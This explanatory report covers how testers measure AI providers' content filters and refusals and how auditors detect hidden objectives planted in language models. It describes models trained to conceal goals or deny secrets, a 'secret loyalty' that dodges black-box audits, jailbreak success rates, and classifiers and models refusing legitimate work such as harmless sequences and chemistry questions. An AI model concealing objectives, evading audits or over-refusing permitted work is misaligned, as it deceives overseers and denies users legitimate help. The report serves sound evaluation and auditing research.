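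A tester can rule out many of these causes by querying the reference again on the same day, with several temperatures and instructions. If the reference has changed too, the company has probably updated its model. If only the reseller differs, a new set of questions will show whether the result was a fluke. The tester can then ask the reseller which model version, number format and hidden instructions it uses. Fang and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to investigate, and kept the platforms anonymous.

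## Provider content filters and how they are measured

A hosted service can also withhold an answer on purpose. The provider trains the model to decline some requests and usually adds content filters for prompts and answers. It may also restrict the accounts of customers who repeatedly break its rules. To judge how well these measures work, a tester has to find out which were applied in each case. The tester can then count the violations that the service missed and the legitimate requests that it blocked.

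### Four kinds of enforcement

| Kind | What happens | What the provider would change to correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | The model writes a reply that declines the request | The model's post-training |
| Input block | A filter stops the prompt before the model answers | The input filter or its threshold |
| Output block | A filter withholds the answer or cuts it short | The output filter or its threshold |
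| Account restriction | The provider limits a customer, or one of the customer's users, because of earlier requests | The monitoring rules, or the decision on that account |

Suppose a pharmacist's app asks for the safe dose of a common painkiller and gets no answer. The input filter may have blocked the question, the model may have declined it, or the provider may have restricted the account. If the model declined, the filter's engineers will find nothing wrong when a tester reports that the filter is too strict about medicines. If the account is restricted, every question will fail, however it is worded. A tester can easily check for a restriction by sending an unrelated harmless question from the same account.

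### Status codes and annotations

A web service returns a numerical status code with every reply. A code of 200 means the server handled the request successfully, and 400 means something was wrong with the request. Providers differ in which code they return for blocked content.

| Provider | Prompt blocked | Answer blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Status 400 with the error code `content_filter` | Status 200 with the finish reason `content_filter` |
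| Google (Gemini on its cloud platform) | A `blockReason` in the feedback on the prompt | A finish reason such as `SAFETY` or `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`, with the text removed |
| Anthropic | Status 200 with the stop reason `refusal` and no text | The same stop reason after part of the answer |

The first two rows come from Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* and Google's *Safety and content filters*. Anthropic's row is less clear because its documentation describes when a block arrives, and a block that arrives before any text doesn't prove that a filter checked only the prompt.

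According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, status 400 means that a request failed the company's input or copyright checks. Real filter blocks arrive with status 200. A test program that was written for Microsoft's service and counts every 400 as a filter block would therefore miss every real block on Claude and count malformed requests as blocks.

Two Anthropic pages disagree about when a reply has the stop reason `refusal`. According to one, this happens when a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) intervenes, whereas the customer receives ordinary text when the model itself declines. According to the billing guide for Claude Fable 5, both cases produce `refusal`, and an accompanying category identifies the classifier. Testers should therefore save the stop reason, category and text of every reply.

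OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the error code `cyber_policy` can mean that OpenAI has temporarily revoked a customer's access to a model. For customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, the same code can also mean that a filter stopped a single request. OpenAI may also hold back a streamed answer while it runs further checks, so a tester measuring response times could mistake a safety check for a cache miss. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* adds that a notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean the customer broke a rule.

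Some services return more than a code. Microsoft's service can report each text's risk category, its severity on a four-level scale, and whether the filter acted. Customers can get these annotations even for severity levels they have chosen not to block, so a tester can study how the filter classifies text separately from its blocking threshold. Amazon's cloud service reports its assessments of the input and the output separately, according to AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment*.

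### When no filter has acted

If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the service returns the answer unfiltered and adds an error message to the filter results. A tester who overlooks the message would report the missing block as a classification error, even though the filter didn't run.

Google's configurable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. When off, they block nothing and return no scores, so a tester who keeps the default settings measures only the model and the protections that customers can't turn off. Google's code `OTHER` covers unsupported languages among other reasons, which could distort a comparison of how the filter treats different languages.

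The text may also come from a different model. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, an Opus model answers instead by default in Anthropic's apps, but API customers have to turn this feature on. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that for about an hour afterward, the service can send later turns of the conversation straight to the replacement. Those turns carry no marker of a new refusal, so the tester has to check the model name in the response.

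Blocks within one conversation aren't independent either. Anthropic warns that continuing after a refusal without resetting the conversation leads to more refusals. Ten blocked replies in a row might reflect a single flagged message, so a tester estimating a block rate should start a new conversation for each trial. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* notes that the checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model reads, so the flagged text may not be the tester's own.

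A safeguard is hardest to identify when it gives no visible sign. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its documentation for Fable 5 that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing advanced language models and would not notify the user (Willison, 2026). Someone testing the model's programming skills could have mistaken this limit for a lack of ability. After protests, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

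### Counting a filter's mistakes

Once the tester knows that a filter acted, each request falls into one of four groups. A true positive is a violation that the filter flags, and a false negative is a violation that it misses. A false positive is a permitted request that it flags, and a true negative is a permitted request that it lets through. Two ratios summarise most of what people want to know:

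recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives).

Recall is the share of violations that the filter catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The false positive rate is the share of permitted requests that the filter flags.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 break its policy. The filter catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest.

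| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

The filter raises 5,945 flags, and 950 of them are correct, so its precision is about 16 per cent. It wrongly flags only one permitted request in 200, but permitted requests outnumber violations by 999 to 1, so most of the flagged requests are legitimate.

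The filter is still useful, because a flagged request has a 16 per cent chance of breaking the policy, 160 times the 0.1 per cent chance for a random request. But a provider that suspended an account after one flag would usually punish someone whose request was allowed.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The filter classifies 99.5 per cent of the requests correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.9 per cent.

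### Missed violations and blocked users

Most filters give each text a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate users. The middle row of the table below repeats the example, and the other two rows show what the same filter might do at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Violations missed | Permitted requests flagged | Precision |
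|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 200 | 500 | 62% |
| Medium | 950 | 50 | 4,995 | 16% |
| Low | 990 | 10 | 29,970 | 3% |

Moving from the high to the medium threshold catches 150 more violations and blocks about 4,500 more legitimate requests, or 30 for each extra violation caught. Moving from medium to low blocks about 620 more legitimate requests for each extra violation caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm a missed violation could do. A provider is unlikely to block 620 legitimate requests to stop one insult, but it might do so to stop one person from getting help with a biological weapon.

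Anthropic made this kind of choice for Fable 5. In its account of the model's biology safeguards, Anthropic writes that it expected many false positives and knew they would frustrate legitimate users, but accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. On its help page, Anthropic calls the model's safeguards "intentionally broad" and doesn't recommend the model for professional biology research.

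Broad safeguards also make errors harder to define. If a policy covers most virology questions, blocking a vaccine researcher's question is a true positive under the policy but a mistake from the researcher's point of view. A tester should state which definition of error was used to label the test data, because the same filter can have very different error rates under the two.

Instead of blocking a flagged request, a provider can send it to a slower but more accurate filter, a less capable model or a human reviewer. A false positive then does less harm to the user, so the provider can set a lower threshold for flagging.

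### An audit of five moderation services

Several companies sell filters as a separate product, which websites use to screen comments and posts. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these filters on hate speech. The tests used about five million queries, sent between March and August 2024, with text from four collections that people had already labelled. Half of the text in each collection was hateful.

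The services did best on Civil Comments, a collection of fairly long comments written by people. For the overall results below, the researchers used only comments on which all the labellers agreed.

| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Hateful comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% |
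| Google Natural Language API | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Google's service missed the fewest hateful comments, but it flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Perspective, made by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, missed more than twice as many hateful comments as Amazon's service, though their AUCs, which don't depend on the threshold, were almost equal at 97.2 and 97.4 per cent. The gap between these two therefore comes more from their thresholds than from how well they distinguish hateful comments from harmless ones, and a website could narrow it by setting its own threshold.

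About 92 per cent of Amazon's flags were correct on this balanced collection. If the error rates stayed the same, only about 1 per cent of flags would be correct on a website where one comment in 1,000 was hateful, and 58 per cent where one in ten was. A website therefore has to estimate how common hate speech is among its own comments before it can predict a filter's precision from a published test.

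All five services performed poorly on hateful messages that contain no slurs. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of such messages, Perspective flagged only 1.2 per cent of the harmless texts but missed 75.4 per cent of the hateful ones.

The services also tended to treat the names of minority groups as signs of hatred. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Hartmann and colleagues examined this tendency with pairs of sentences that differed only in the group they named. They subtracted the minority version's hate score from the majority version's. The average difference for the word "gay" was −0.24, which is the difference when the majority version scores 0.10 and the minority version 0.34. This test doesn't require anyone to judge whether a sentence is hateful, because the two scores should be the same either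 way.

The other tests depend heavily on judgement. Two of the researchers reread about 2,000 of the apparent errors. Depending on the service, they judged 2 to 13 per cent of the sampled false positives to be hateful and 7 to 12 per cent of the sampled false negatives to be harmless. The true error rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than those calculated from the original labels. The services may also have changed since 2024, so the study is more useful for understanding how filters fail than for choosing which one to buy today.

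### Tests of excessive refusal

Researchers measure excessive refusal with prompts that look dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench-Hard is a set of 1,000 such prompts. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) uses it to study changes to a model's weights and calculates that a refusal rate measured on 1,000 prompts has a margin of error of at most 3.1 percentage points.

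That margin covers only the choice of prompts, not any mistakes by the small classifier that decided whether each reply was a refusal. Other researchers search replies for typical refusal phrases, which is simpler but cruder. For example, "I'm sorry to hear that your flight was cancelled" contains an apology but may begin a helpful answer.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of AI agents on security tasks, counted a reply as a refusal if the provider reported a content filter, or if the reply contained a phrase from a list and didn't use any of the agent's tools. The paper describes its text detector as a heuristic. Refusal rates from its two benchmarks aren't comparable, because on one only failed attempts could count as refused, while on the other a refusal anywhere in the record counted, even if the agent later solved the task.

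*BioFirewall* (2026) shows how much the counting rule can matter. Its researchers had Claude models screen biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless, and the models often declined to assess a sequence.

| Model | Declined to assess toxins | Declined to assess harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

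Opus 4.8 declined far fewer harmless sequences than Sonnet 5, while the difference between them on toxins was small enough to be chance. Haiku 4.5 never declined, so a test that measured only excessive refusal would have ranked it first, but it also flagged no toxins. It rejected only one sequence, a harmless one, on the grounds that it contained invalid characters.

Suppose a model declines to assess 83 of 100 toxins and flags one of the other 17. Its recall is 6 per cent (1 in 17) if refusals are left out, and 84 per cent if each refusal counts as a detection. In the *BioFirewall* data, the choice between these rules changed the measured recall by about a factor of ten. Neither rule is wrong, but declining isn't the same as recognising a toxin, especially for a model that also declines more than a third of harmless sequences. Reporting refusals separately from correct and incorrect answers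 avoids the problem.

### Anthropic's measurements of its own classifiers

Providers can measure their filters on real traffic, which outsiders never see. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures among the providers discussed here. In 2025 it added classifiers to Claude that check both prompts and answers. It ran a set of automated jailbreak attempts against the model with and without the classifiers. Without them, 86 per cent of the attempts succeeded, compared with 4.4 per cent with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95 per cent of the attempts that the model would have let through. Calculating this share requires both results.

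*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the refusal rate on traffic from Claude's free and Pro plans wasn't significantly higher with its classifiers than without them. However, the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50 per cent of the chemistry questions in the MMLU benchmark and 26.05 per cent of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions.

An average refusal rate over all users can hide a small group whose requests are often blocked by mistake. If one request in 1,000 were an advanced chemistry question and the filter blocked 26 per cent of those, the overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.026 percentage points. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, which suggests that the small ones had learned too little chemistry.

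Anthropic described a second version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). A check of the model's internal activations, which takes very little computing, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation before it. According to a summary by United Nations University, the first check flags about 5.5 per cent of exchanges. The whole system refused 0.05 per cent of traffic in its first week of use. Most of the first check's flags can be wrong, because a false flag at that stage only uses some extra computing.

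The university's summary calls the 0.05 per cent a false positive rate and compares it with 0.38 per cent for the first version. That comparison is unreliable because the older figure was an increase in refusals of harmless requests, while the newer one is the share of all traffic that the system refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so wrongly refused requests made up at most 0.05 per cent of traffic. The figure also doesn't measure how many violations the system missed.

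To look for missed violations, Anthropic had people spend more than 1,700 hours attacking the classifiers. It reported the number of serious weaknesses they found per thousand queries, so that longer campaigns wouldn't make a system look worse. Ordinary conversations by participants who weren't really trying would make this rate misleadingly low, so the researchers counted queries only from participants who had more than 5 per cent of their requests refused by the classifiers. The rate still depends on the participants' skill, and a real attacker may be more persistent.

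An outside tester could hardly check a refusal rate as low as 0.05 per cent, because 1,000 harmless requests would produce an average of only 0.5 refusals. Estimating the rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 190,000 requests, and they would have to resemble the provider's real traffic, which the tester can't see.

For its 2026 models, Anthropic has described the direction of its filters' errors more often than their size. When it redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong at resisting misuse. That assessment does not address how the classifier affects programmers.

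Since September 2026 or earlier, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before any output, in categories where it measures few false positives. These include biology but not cybersecurity, which suggests that the cybersecurity classifier makes more mistakes. However, Anthropic's developer documentation refers to low "volumes" of false positives, while its help page refers to low rates. A category with few requests could have a low volume of false positives but a high rate.

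### Why evaluators switch filters off

Evaluators such as the UK government's AI Security Institute sometimes test a model with the provider's filters switched off to find out what the model itself can do. Suppose a filter blocks 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and the model solves 20 of the other 40. If blocked tasks count as failures, as they did in one of the benchmarks in *Beyond Success Rate*, the score is 20 per cent. Without the filter, it could be anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

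The difference between a provider's filter and a model's ability matters because a filter is easier to remove than an ability. A filter can fail to run, as Microsoft's documentation acknowledges, and a provider may relax it for approved customers. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without it. If 2.5 per cent of harmful requests succeed on each of two services, one may have a weak model and the other a capable model behind a good filter, in which case a filter outage would matter far more on the second.

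Tests with the filters on measure what an ordinary customer can get from the service. Comparing the results with those from tests with the filters off shows how much of the protection comes from the filters. Evaluators usually need the provider's help to run the tests without filters, because customers can't turn off every layer. For example, Gemini's core protections against severe harms are always active, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*.

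### How filter tests differ from other security tests

Measuring a filter differs from other tests but draws on much of the same knowledge. Knowing how post-training produces refusals helps testers distinguish the model's refusals from the filter's blocks, and knowing how streaming works helps them understand why a block can arrive in the middle of a sentence. A filter can also err when it splits text differently from the model it guards.

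| | Test for a weakness in the service | Test of a content filter |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Can one customer learn about another's prompts? | What share of violations does the filter miss? |
| Evidence | A difference that chance can't explain | Error rates on a labelled test set |
| Material sent | Often harmless or random text | Includes examples that break the policy |
| Main danger of publishing | Others exploit the flaw before the provider repairs it | Missed examples help people who want the forbidden content |

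Measuring a filter takes more evidence than showing that a cache leaks, which one convincing demonstration can establish. Every filter misses some violations, so a single miss shows very little. The tester needs a large set of labelled examples and should report results by category and language, since an average can hide a group that the filter treats badly.

Permission is also harder to get, because the test requires requests that look like abuse. OpenAI warns organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests to GPT-5 and withdraws access if they continue, usually after seven days. Customers can attach an identifier to each of their users so that a block affects only that user, but OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier. A tester who started without an agreement might lose access halfway through, and would then record every remaining request as blocked.

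OpenAI and Anthropic offer verified access for security work, but with limits. OpenAI's approval applies only to a particular person or service, project and model. Anthropic limits individual applicants to the tier for defensive work and warns that approved users may still meet refusals and blocks on permitted work. If a provider relaxes its filters for approved users, those users' test results won't show what ordinary customers experience.

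False positives are much easier to study. A hospital can send a few hundred of its own routine questions, with personal details removed, and count how many the service blocks. Users can report a block that looks mistaken to OpenAI's customer support, which asks for the exact message, the model, the time and the request ID. For safety or security problems, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* directs people to the company's vulnerability disclosure programme.

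Filter test results can also go out of date while the model's name stays the same. Google doesn't update the configurable filters of a model it has already released, so a result for one version should remain valid. But Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on 6 August 2026, two months after the model's launch, so a test from July would be a poor guide to the service in September.

Testers can usually publish wrongly blocked questions, because the questions are harmless. A list of missed violations, however, would help people looking for forbidden content, and the provider may need weeks to retrain the filter. Testers can instead publish the error rates and the labelling method, and send the missed examples to the provider privately. It is worth withholding some examples even from the provider, because if its engineers train the filter on all of them, a second test with the same set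 will make the repair look better than it is.

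## Evidence on whether background knowledge makes testers more effective

Researchers who know how language models work have published many of the weaknesses found in hosted services, but it is unclear from this how much their knowledge helped. They are also more likely than other testers to have research budgets, time for testing and a reason to publish.

### Three separate claims

"Background knowledge helps" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

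| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge gives testers ideas for tests that nobody would otherwise try | A finding that followed from theory, and that people without the theory had every chance to make but didn't |
| Knowledge helps testers interpret results | Testers with and without training examine the same outputs, and more of the trained ones identify the cause |
| Knowledge raises the number of weaknesses that testers find | Testers with and without training get the same time and targets, and the trained ones find more |

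There is reasonable evidence that knowledge leads to new tests. The measurement of the hidden dimensions of OpenAI's models started from the algebra of the output layer, and the caching audit started from how transformers store earlier computation. Nobody is likely to collect thousands of lists of log-probabilities and calculate their singular values without a reason to expect a pattern. The caching audit is weaker evidence, because an alert customer might have noticed unusually fast replies without knowing any theory.

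There is less evidence on whether background knowledge helps testers interpret a model's output. Several people noticed ChatGPT's odd output in 2023, but only Nasr and colleagues are known to have recognised it as training data. Their knowledge of memorisation probably helped, but so did their large index of web text, which most people don't have.

Neither example shows that background knowledge helps testers find more weaknesses. A tester with a theory may spend a month on an idea that fails, while a colleague finds ten weaknesses by asking ordinary questions.

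### What interviews with testers show

Most studies of testers concern red teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who red-teamed language models in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. Eight had doctorates, but two had only finished high school and one had dropped out of community college. Their jobs ranged from research scientist and penetration tester to artist and inventory worker at a cannabis farm.

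The interviews produced a list of 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Inie and colleagues describe the testers as having an "alchemist mindset", which suggests trial and error more than deduction from theory. The interviews show that people without formal training can do this work. They can't show who does it best, because the researchers recruited people already prominent in online discussions, then asked them to recommend others. This method probably missed people who tried briefly, found nothing and gave up.

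For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of test prompts. The interviewees' disciplines influenced whether they treated red teaming as open exploration or as a classification task. The researchers also concluded that the interviewees' idea of risk led them to overlook who the user was and how the model was being used. A tester's training may therefore affect what they look for, but interviews can't show whether it affects how many faults they find.

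Job titles don't reliably show how much experience a tester has. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people involved in red teaming in China, including engineers, product managers and outsourced testers. More than half had been doing red teaming for less than a year.

### Why success stories can't show cause

Published discoveries can make training look useful even if it has no effect. Suppose 200 trained and 800 untrained people test a service, and 5 per cent of each group find a weakness. Among those who find one, 80 per cent of the trained people but only 10 per cent of the untrained write a paper. Trained people would then write 8 of the 12 papers, even though they were no more likely to find a weakness.

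| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| People who test the service | 200 | 800 |
| People who find a weakness | 10 | 40 |
| People who publish one | 8 | 4 |

Trained people would account for two-thirds of the papers, even though they made only a fifth of the discoveries and were no more likely to succeed than untrained people.

Records of every attempt, including failures, avoid this problem, but some others remain. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) analysed attacks by about 300 paid testers and noted that some testers may have been more effective than others. But the testers had attacked different models, some had chosen more harmful topics, and they came from two recruitment platforms. The researchers adjusted for these differences statistically, but they could only adjust for what they had measured. People who choose to study computer science may also differ from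 others in patience or curiosity.

### The missing comparison

A search of research preprints found no controlled experiment comparing testers with and without technical training, though one may have appeared elsewhere. The closest substitute is a study of 92 participants from different backgrounds by Yu and colleagues, as summarised by Inie and colleagues. People without computing training or expertise in language models were able to jailbreak the models, but participants who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often.

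This is some evidence that knowledge helps, but the participants assessed themselves, and their confidence may partly reflect past success. Knowing about jailbreaks also differs from knowing how a tokeniser or a cache works, since a person can collect effective prompts from the internet without understanding why they work.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment on a different question in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*. They asked 71 university students to find faults in a shopping assistant, once alone and once with AI help. The students came from fields that included computer science, design, public policy and business, and most had never done red teaming. They had 12 minutes for each attempt, and about half worked with AI help first.

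| | Alone | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the assistant | 248 | 310 |
| Messages that exposed a fault | 11 | 51 |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |

The 71 students had only 11 successes between them when they worked alone for 12 minutes. Some beginners can therefore find faults in that time, but at least 60 of these students found none.

The AI help included a suggestion generator that drew on a table of 12 attack strategies, with the faults each usually exposes and some worked examples. Part of the improvement may have come from giving beginners an expert's list of things to try. But the program also saved them effort by writing the messages, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The table covered ways to persuade or mislead an assistant, not the model's internals.

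It is difficult to compare people by expertise, partly because organisers disagree about what counts as expertise. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), some organisers require highly specialised degrees, while others ask for experience in red teaming or a relevant field. AI models used as testers are often just told to act as an expert, with little explanation of what that means.

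### Finding a hidden objective

Researchers can plant a flaw in a model and ask testers to find it. The researchers then know the right answer, which they rarely do with a commercial service. Most of these experiments vary the testers' access or tools, not their training.

In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams different levels of access to a model with a concealed objective, and three of them discovered the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Four teams are too few for a general conclusion. Even if they had all worked under the same conditions, a result of three in four would be compatible with a true success rate from 30 to 95 per cent. The teams also consisted of different people, so differences in their results could reflect skill as easily as access.

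Such exercises are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't look for it again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human testers with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They made 56 versions of an open model, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours (such as constant flattery or a bias against AI regulation), two ways of teaching the behaviour, and two ways of training the model not to admit it.

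The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a special way of sampling text, with the agent writing the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same sampling methods, with a helper model writing many varied inputs | 51.6–58.0% |
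| Chat and a tool that altered the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The second and third rows give the agent the same kind of access to the model. The agent's success rate rose by about half or more when another program used that access systematically. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one of the sampling methods, the agent never tried it. This is indirect evidence that skill matters, because the agent evidently gained little from access to a useful method without knowing when and how to use it. The agent was an AI model, though, and people may have different difficulties.

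White-box tools, which read or change a model's internal activations, did worse than the best black-box ones. They helped with some models but could also mislead the agent. The honesty tool, for instance, often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up on these false confessions.

The agent also misinterpreted good evidence. It received summaries that directly described one model becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but it mistook this for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and so missed the planted flaw. This supports the idea that finding evidence and understanding it are separate skills, although it doesn't show that technical training improves either.

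The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest type and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. For the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type best resembles an accidental flaw in a commercial model.

### Extracting a known kind of secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared access more directly. They trained open models to use a secret but deny knowing it. The secret was a particular word, an encoded instruction in the prompt, or the user's gender. A small AI auditor had to guess the secret from a single exchange and any extra information each method provided.

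The best methods let the auditor choose the opening words of the model's answer, or had the model write the user's next message. These methods succeeded over 90 per cent of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, although random guessing would be right about the gender 50 per cent of the time. White-box methods also helped, but less. Almost no method worked well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that one token.

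One explanation is that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations at that moment may contain no sign of it. White-box methods looked much better at finding the secret word in an earlier draft of the study, but the researchers had trained those models on too little unrelated text, which made the secret unusually visible in the activations. Correcting this changed the result, so a ranking of methods can depend on a detail of how researchers plant the flaw.

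Cywiński and colleagues call a method black-box if it sends and receives tokens, a definition that covers some techniques hosted services don't allow. Many customers can't write the start of the model's answer, and few can have the model continue a user's message. A tester with an ordinary API key could therefore do much worse than these black-box results suggest.

The experiment also offers indirect evidence about technical knowledge. Having the model write the user's message is based on the hypothesis that training makes a model secretive mainly when it writes as the assistant. The researchers took that idea from Anthropic's exercise, so a theory about training led to a test that worked. But the auditor didn't need to know the theory, and less knowledgeable testers can also use an idea once someone has turned it into a tool.

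### Prior information about the target

Testers may also have specific information about a model, such as a tip from an employee. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) examines how much such information helps. Lamerton and Roger trained open models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that favoured one politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. The models did this about 70 per cent of the time under those conditions and otherwise acted normally.

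The researchers then wrote test prompts for auditors with different amounts of information.

| What the auditor knew | Detection rate of the five fixed methods |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| The above, and when the loyalty appears | 0% |
| That models can be secretly loyal, and the politician's name | 0–17%, depending on method and model |

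Detection improved when testers knew which politician the model was loyal to, but not when they knew only when the loyalty appears. Each rate is based on 30 answers, so the highest, 17 per cent, represents five detections. Zero detections in 30 answers is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent, though the zeros held across all methods and models.

An auditor who doesn't know which politician to test could try every combination of politician and circumstance, but with 500 politicians, 100 circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination, this would take a million conversations. General knowledge of how models work does little to shorten the list of combinations, whereas a political analyst might be able to rule out most of the politicians.

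Access to the training data made a large difference. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations, gave an AI monitor 100 samples from each mixture and asked it to rate how worrying each one was. When one example in eight was harmful, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were harmful. When only about one in 32 was harmful, one of the three samples with the highest rating was. These counts are small, but even one correct flag could start an investigation. Customers of a hosted service can't see the training data, so they can't run this check however much they know about transformers.

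### A blinded audit of medical models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra as an auditor of programs that predict whether a stroke patient will die or become dependent on care. These programs are smaller than language models. Liu and Yang trained eight of them on data from a large clinical trial and made three flawed copies of each.

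Each copy had one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some predicted a sudden jump in risk with no medical reason. In the first type, for example, a patient whose risk should have been 50 per cent received a prediction of 27 per cent.

GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times, without knowing which had flaws. It could send a model data for made-up patients and see the predictions, but not the model's internals. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of the 24 flawed models, or 96 per cent. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is 80 to 99 per cent.

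Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to search for the same flaws, and it found all 24. They wrote it knowing which three types to look for, and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own medical knowledge instead of a list, but its instructions also named the three types. The experiment therefore can't show how well either one would find a flaw that nobody had thought to describe.

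GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60 per cent failed a test fixed in advance. Most of those described real features that were too small to count or affected only some patients. The researchers couldn't find the reported problem in 15 per cent of the 1,089 reports. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the planted flaw came first on the list, which would help a busy reader. But audits of models without planted flaws produced even longer lists, so a long list didn't indicate a bad model.

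Seeing a model's weights made little difference. For two of the models, Liu and Yang repeated the audit with the weights available and asked GPT-6 Astra to describe each model as a formula. The formulas explained 95.1 per cent of the variation in predictions when GPT-6 Astra had the weights and 94.7 per cent when it did not. Their earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), reached a similar conclusion with simulated networks of up to 38,401 weights. The AI auditors needed a calculation tool to handle the larger networks, but once they had it, they did equally well with or without the weights.

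These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and an auditor can vary each of 25 patient details in turn, whereas nobody can explore all possible prompts that way. The planted flaws were also large, and the only one GPT-6 Astra missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

### The case for simpler methods

People can find many faults without technical knowledge. For example, a customer finds one when a chatbot gives them the wrong refund policy. In the *AuditBench* experiments, ordinary conversation reliably exposed flattery and self-promotion, and in 60 of 64 runs it revealed that a model withheld information to protect animals.

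Testers need knowledge of the subject to notice other faults. Park and colleagues mention mushroom-foraging books, suspected of being written by AI, that told readers to identify species by smell or taste. Mycologists consider this advice life-threatening, but an expert on transformers might notice nothing wrong with it.

Automated search can also replace some human effort. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and manual attempts at the same security challenges. Automated attempts succeeded more often on most challenges, especially those that called for systematic search, while people sometimes did better on those that needed a creative idea. If the people who wrote programs were also more skilled, their skill would explain part of the advantage.

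In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's automated red teamer had a higher average success rate than human testers on a set of tasks for which both had written attacks. The researchers caution that this doesn't make it better than people at everything. A good average on known types of attack is also weak evidence of whether a system would try to measure a model's hidden dimension.

The experiments and examples suggest where technical knowledge, subject knowledge, access and automation are each useful, but they measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the four.

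| Resource | Where it seems to help | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | Faults that leave a faint pattern in scores, timings or token counts | No experiment isolates its effect on the number of faults found |
| Subject knowledge | Answers that look plausible but are wrong or dangerous | The evidence consists mostly of examples |
| Greater access | Hidden behaviour that rarely appears in answers, especially if auditors can see the training data | The benefit varies with the model and the tool |
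| Automation | Large searches for a type of fault that someone can describe | Success often depends on knowing the type in advance, and false reports take time to check |

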